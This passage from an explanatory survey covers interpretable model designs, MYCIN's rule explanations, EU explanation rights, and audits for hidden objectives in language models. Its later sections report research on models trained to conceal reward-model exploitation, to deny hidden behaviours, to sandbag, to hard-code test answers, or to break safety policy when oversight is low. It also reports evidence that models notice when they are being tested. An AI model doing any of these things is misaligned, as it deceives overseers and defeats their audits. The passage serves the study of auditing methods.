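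Making a model's choices discrete can by itself sharply reduce its accuracy. Partway through training on addition, the version that still used mixtures got 90.5% of answers right, while the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2%.

### Formulas from the Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the variables separate but makes each one an ordinary number instead of a category. Its Discrete Transformer also divides the work more strictly. Heads only move numbers between positions, and small feed-forward networks, usually with two inputs each, do all the arithmetic except a final weighted sum. A falling temperature again turns mixtures into single choices.

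They extract the code in three steps:

1. For each head, test whether it always copies from a fixed distance back, or always copies the largest or smallest number among the last few.
2. For each small network, record its inputs and outputs and search for a short formula that fits them.
3. Start from the output, drop variables with very small weights, and replace each remaining variable with its formula until only the input is left.

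One task is to compute XOR for the last two bits. Writing *c* for the current bit and *p* for the previous one, the extracted program first computes

*v* = 3.57(*p* − 0.41)(*c* − 0.41) − 0.61

and then outputs −0.56*v* + 0.17*c* + 0.17*p*. These numbers look as arbitrary as any weights. Multiplying them out gives, apart from rounding,

*c* + *p* − 2*cp*

which is 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones.

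The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, including remainders after division by 3 and the larger of two numbers. They reached 98% on balanced brackets, 67% on division by 3 and 2% on the motion of a charged particle in a magnetic field. They also closely matched five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object. However, Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules the formula search can't express, such as recognising palindromes, so the benchmark favours the method. None of the tasks involves ordinary language.

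The extracted rule depends partly on the restrictions placed on the model. To find the larger of two numbers, *p* and *c*, the model normally computes *p* + ReLU(*c* − *p*). When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward networks, it learned an attention head that copies the larger number directly. A readable program may therefore correctly describe the model it was extracted from but be poor evidence of how an ordinary transformer does the same task.

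### Transformers with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used a looser restriction that still lets a model learn from real text, in this case Python code. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep shrinks during training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron in an ordinary model has thousands of connections, but one in these models has only a few dozen, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

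A Python string can be in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The researchers found the part of a sparse model that chooses the closing mark by removing as much of the rest as possible, fixing the removed activations at their averages. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string. There, a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

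The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and the individual numbers that components read or write) and nine connections. On its own it does the task almost perfectly, and removing it badly damages the model's performance. The circuit is close to a written rule, "if the string opened with a double quotation mark, close it with one". Its main parts have 41 connections in all, and the circuit uses only nine of them, so it isn't completely separate from the rest of the model.

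Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they use a related method.

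Across 20 simple tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. Although the circuits were small, a researcher needed about a day to interpret each one.

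### Can pruning invent a circuit?

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task: continuing a phrase with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing the right pronoun.

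Other circuits worked differently from the model they came from. In sentences like "When Leo was at the shop, Mia urged him", the pronoun matches the first name. If the two names always differ in gender, choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name works just as well. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences whose names differed in gender, and many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those same-gender cases right, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

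Drori set removed activations to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. The results are stronger evidence against this way of finding circuits than against sparse training. The quotation circuit also has better support, because Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of its nodes with separate interventions.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a use that can be described, instead of starting from a chosen task. For each weight, they found the places in a text where removing that weight changes the predictions most, and had a language model write a condition that picks out those places. One weight, for example, mainly affects predictions near words like "called" and "shouted".

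They then tested the condition on new text. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.004. Putting it back only where the condition holds must undo at least 0.003 of this, and putting it back everywhere else must undo no more than 0.001. The condition also may not cover more than half of the text. These are the shares of non-zero feed-forward weights that reliably passed:

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
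|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

This test gives unusually direct evidence on whether people can recognise rules in single weights. They sometimes can in sparse models, but almost never in ordinary ones. The test covers only when a weight matters, so passing it establishes the condition of a rule but not its result.

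### Readable models at larger sizes

Sparse models are still difficult to keep readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (as of November 2026). Researchers are trying several workarounds. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed which mark the ordinary model was more likely to produce. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes attention sparser by training an existing model further.

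*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) restricts activations instead of weights. Each layer of its small story model has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active can affect the output at any token. Short descriptions of the neurons predicted with 87% accuracy when they would fire, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many neurons.

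The largest of these readable designs is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, put a layer of concepts just before the output. More than 33,000 of the concepts have names, and training rewards the model for detecting them in text. The score of every possible token is then an exact sum:

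score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

A reader can see how much each named concept contributed to a word, and can strengthen or weaken that concept. In tests on smaller models across a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

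This is the strongest evidence that Rudin's argument could extend to language, but only Steerling's last step is readable. Concepts, including unnamed ones, account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions. An ordinary transformer with billions of weights computes which concepts are active. The list of concepts can show that "academic publishing" raised a word's score, but not what in the text activated that concept.

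## Explaining decisions and auditing models without readable rules

Steerling can list the named concepts that raised a word's score, but most language models cannot. People still ask why a model made a decision or whether it contains a forbidden rule, as they could with a rule-based program. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, is a good comparison because its designers built it to answer such questions.

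### A program that cited its own rules

MYCIN advised doctors on infections by asking questions and applying hundreds of written rules. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY instead of answering, and MYCIN prints RULE037: if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 out of 1) that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. MYCIN adds that the first three conditions already hold. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to see the evidence for a condition, which in one case is the doctor's own answer ("You said so").

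These explanations are accurate because MYCIN prints the rule it is applying. Its designers built every rule from 60 standard parts, so the program can translate any rule into English part by part.

MYCIN also keeps two lists for each kind of information, one of the rules that use it and one of the rules that draw conclusions about it. When a doctor asks what a past urinary or genital procedure indicates about an organism's identity, MYCIN names rules 156, 163 and 190. If a hospital decided that this information should play no part in identifying organisms, an auditor could read the three rules, delete them, and follow the lists to check that the information didn't affect the identification indirectly through other rules.

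The auditor could also calculate the effect of deleting a rule. When two pieces of evidence support a conclusion with certainties *a* and *b*, MYCIN combines them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). In one consultation, the doctor's answer gave *E. coli* a certainty of 0.3, and three rules raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. The second rule, RULE084, must have contributed a certainty of about 0.15, since 0.47 + 0.15 × 0.53 = 0.55. Without it, the final certainty would be about 0.69, if nothing else depended on that rule.

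Readable rules still leave some questions open. According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, MYCIN's rules condense models of disease that the program does not contain. Its WHY command can therefore show the rule but not the medical reason for it. Searching the rules for a forbidden input, such as race, can also miss inputs that correlate with it, as age and criminal history do in the COMPAS case.

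### The legal right to an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what a company must tell someone about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. When she asked how it had reached her score, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

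The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that seriously affect them. In an Austrian case, an expert for the court thought this should include the customer's data, the mathematical formula and the value she received for each factor.

The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, holding that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand well enough to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. (Even with the plural network's four weights, a reader has to do arithmetic to learn why "box" gets -es.) The company must explain the decision however complex its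 system is. If it claims trade secrets, it must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. A person has this right when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly harms their interests, even if a human makes the final decision. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act also sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as logging and technical documentation. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

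### What an operator could truthfully provide

Suppose a bank lets a language model decide on loan applications, and a rejected applicant asks why. The bank could hand over the model's billions of weights, but the court considered that kind of formula insufficient. It could prompt the model to explain the decision, but the explanation may not match the computation. Claude's explanation of an addition described carrying a 1, although its circuit had added in another way. The bank would need separate evidence to present the model's explanation as the procedure "actually applied".

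A more promising option is to change the application and run the model again. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court said that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The bank might find that the model rejects the original application in 96 runs out of 100, and the same application with a higher income in only 8. That would be true and useful to report, and the bank could do so without understanding any of the model's weights. But the test covers only the changes someone thought of trying. This is a greater limitation for a letter to the bank than for a credit score with a fixed list of inputs, because a letter can vary in spelling, tone and many other ways.

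The bank might also use a tool that describes activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model for this purpose. The first turns an activation vector h into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction ĥ. The score is

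1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained versions for three Claude models score between 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this score measures the wrong thing. A text can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing it. The texts contain false statements, including phrases that never occurred in the model's input.

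Their objection is weaker where researchers have tested a text by intervening on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the text for its activation mentioned this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and converted both versions back into vectors. Adding the difference to the model's activation changed the rhyme to fit "mouse" in about half the attempts. A bank could use such a tool to find possible reasons, but it would have to test each one before giving it to an applicant.

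### The auditing game

Safety auditors look for aims that a model's developers don't know about. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic turned this search into a game by giving a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it.

The model's training text included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study supposedly found 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, the auditors had to go beyond spotting a bias, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe, and discover the aim behind it, which was to do whatever reward models would score highly.

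Three of the four teams succeeded. All three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts meant to get revealing answers from the model. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed. Because it lacked both the weights and the data, its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Later experiments with AI agents as auditors suggest that the training data mattered a great deal. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents only the text from the first stage of training, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. Agents that also had the data from later stages did worse, because they mostly searched the later data.

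In the harder test, agents had to find the objective without any training data. Agents that could read activations as English text succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without this tool succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for inspecting the model's internals. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting reward models. The new tool's results also depended on the layer it was applied to. At a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its texts mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

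### Internal tools compared with questioning

A single model is a narrow basis for comparing methods, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of training each behaviour into a model and two ways of training the model not to confess it.

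Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right:

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
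| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They work by having another model write varied inputs, which the auditor rarely did well on its own.

Five internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations instead. They lowered success by three to four percentage points for models that had received the stronger training against confessing.

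Some of these failures came from the auditor. One model hard-coded the expected test answers into its programs, and a sparse autoencoder showed features for programming contests, but the auditor still asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, so stronger auditors may well get more out of the same tools.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) address more directly whether an auditor can recover a rule. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each using one to four of ten labelled facts. For example, a model might agree to break a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated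 facts, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

The auditor, a pair of language models, saw ten decisions and had to predict others. This is how often it was right, where guessing would succeed about half the time:

| Auditor sees | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The same, and what the model says when asked why | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
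| The same ten, and RelP scores | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| The same ten, and sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| The same ten, and circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

RelP, the method that found small agreement circuits in Llama, estimates how much each fact affects the decision. It is the only internal method in the table that clearly helps, and it helps even when the model's explanation is false. But asking the model works slightly better than RelP when the explanation is true.

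Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ *I*(Y; W | D, V, X))

The quantity *I* measures how much W reveals about Y to an auditor who already knows D, V and X. If *I* is 0.02, the best possible auditor gains at most 10 percentage points (√0.01) from W. If the model's explanation already reveals the rule, *I* is zero and no internal tool can help.

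Even with RelP, the auditor often found the right facts without recovering the exact rule. For rules that used four facts, every method was right only 57% to 61% of the time. The conditions were also favourable, because a real auditor has no list of ten labelled facts to choose from.

Internal methods look much better when the auditor knows where to search. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to have planted aims, such as promoting an invented dessert, Lunaria Mousse. They compared features on prompts that brought out each aim with features on harmless prompts, and the feature for the planted aim ranked first in all six runs. But someone has to know the aim to choose prompts that bring it out. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out that an auditor looking for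 a hidden objective has no examples of it.

The newest method has a similar limitation. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) finds a hidden behaviour from the way a model responds to a small amount of further training. The auditor needs examples of that type of behaviour, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The method's rates of missed behaviours and false alarms are still unknown.

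Results from planted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise in ordinary training, a concern that *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises about auditing games in general. Results may also depend on hindsight. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that underperform on purpose. Sparse autoencoders seemed promising, but only in an analysis after the game, when the researchers knew which models were underperforming.

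### Editing one fact

An auditor who finds a bad rule in MYCIN can delete it. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to edit a fact in its weights. Researchers often test such edits with false facts, for example by making a model state that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English.

Most editing methods follow a similar procedure. At the last token of her name, a feed-forward matrix W receives a vector k and outputs Wk. Researchers first search for an output m that makes the model answer "English". They then change the matrix by an amount Δ so that (W + Δ)k is as close as possible to m. If nothing else mattered, the smallest change that gives exactly m would be

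Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

The same matrix also processes every other name. For a token with the vector k′, this edit changes the output by

(m − Wk) × (k · k′) / (k · k)

If k = (2, 0) and k′ = (1, 2), the last factor is 2/4, so the second name receives half of the change intended for Darrieux. Editing methods reduce such effects by also penalising changes to a sample of other facts.

Apart from these side effects, an edit may not teach the model the fact as people understand it. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine recent methods on two open models. After the edit, the models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but they also gave "English" after "is not". When the researchers edited the models with "is not English" instead, the models again completed both sentences with "English". The edit seems to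 link the name to the word regardless of most of the sentence. All nine methods also did much worse when the edited model had to judge whether the new statement was true or false.

A correct edit should change some related facts and leave others alone. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of changing the name of the musician Prince's sibling. The profession of Prince's sibling should change too, and so should the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded the label. The name of Prince's mother should stay the same.

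Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both kinds of effect in GPT-J. The first column below is the share of related facts that changed as they should. The second is the share of facts that should have stayed the same but went from right to wrong:

| Editing method | Changed correctly | Spoiled |
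|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

These figures cover facts closely connected to the edited one, so they don't mean that a single edit ruins most of what a model knows. But they are poor for anyone who wants to correct one statement about a person and keep the rest. Huang and colleagues' own method plans the edits to related facts together and rejects those that look risky. It improves on earlier methods by at least 7% on both measures.

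Standard tests had made editing look more reliable than this. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) argues that these tests rely on unrealistic conditions, and proposes testing with ordinary question answering instead. Models that reason step by step add another difficulty. *CRANE* (2026) covers models that handle images as well as text. Edits deep enough to generalise also destroyed the format of these models' reasoning, while shallower edits did not generalise.

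### Whether behavioural tests are enough

Given these results, one could argue that auditors should concentrate on what a model does rather than on its weights. Applicants are harmed by wrong decisions, whatever weights produced them, and the best tools in AuditBench only generated inputs and read the replies. Researchers can also measure how good such an audit is. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) plants known flaws in the output of medical models, fixes the scoring rules in advance, and gives the auditor only the predictions.

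The main reply is that tests cannot show that a rule is absent. If a model passes all of *n* random tests, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 30,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 1 in 10,000, which would mean 100 failures a day in a system that answers a million requests a day. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. One AuditBench model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Any number of tests could miss this if none of the simulated users claimed to work at Anthropic.

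A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. When Anthropic translated Claude's activations into text, it found signs that Claude thought it was being tested in 26% of problems from a popular coding test, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Šekrst and Geld doubt that such texts reveal a belief, since the activations might only reflect that a prompt looks artificial. The distinction matters little to an auditor, because a model could behave better in tests by using either a belief that it is being tested or a cue that the prompt looks artificial.

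This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but today's internal methods cannot show that a rule is absent either. MYCIN's auditor can do so by reading the whole list of rules. Suppose half of all models had a hidden objective and an auditor's tool never raised a false alarm. If the tool found 15% of the hidden objectives, as the best agents did without training data, a model that passed the audit would still have a 46% chance of having a hidden objective. If it found 58%, the best rate in AuditBench, the chance would be 30%.
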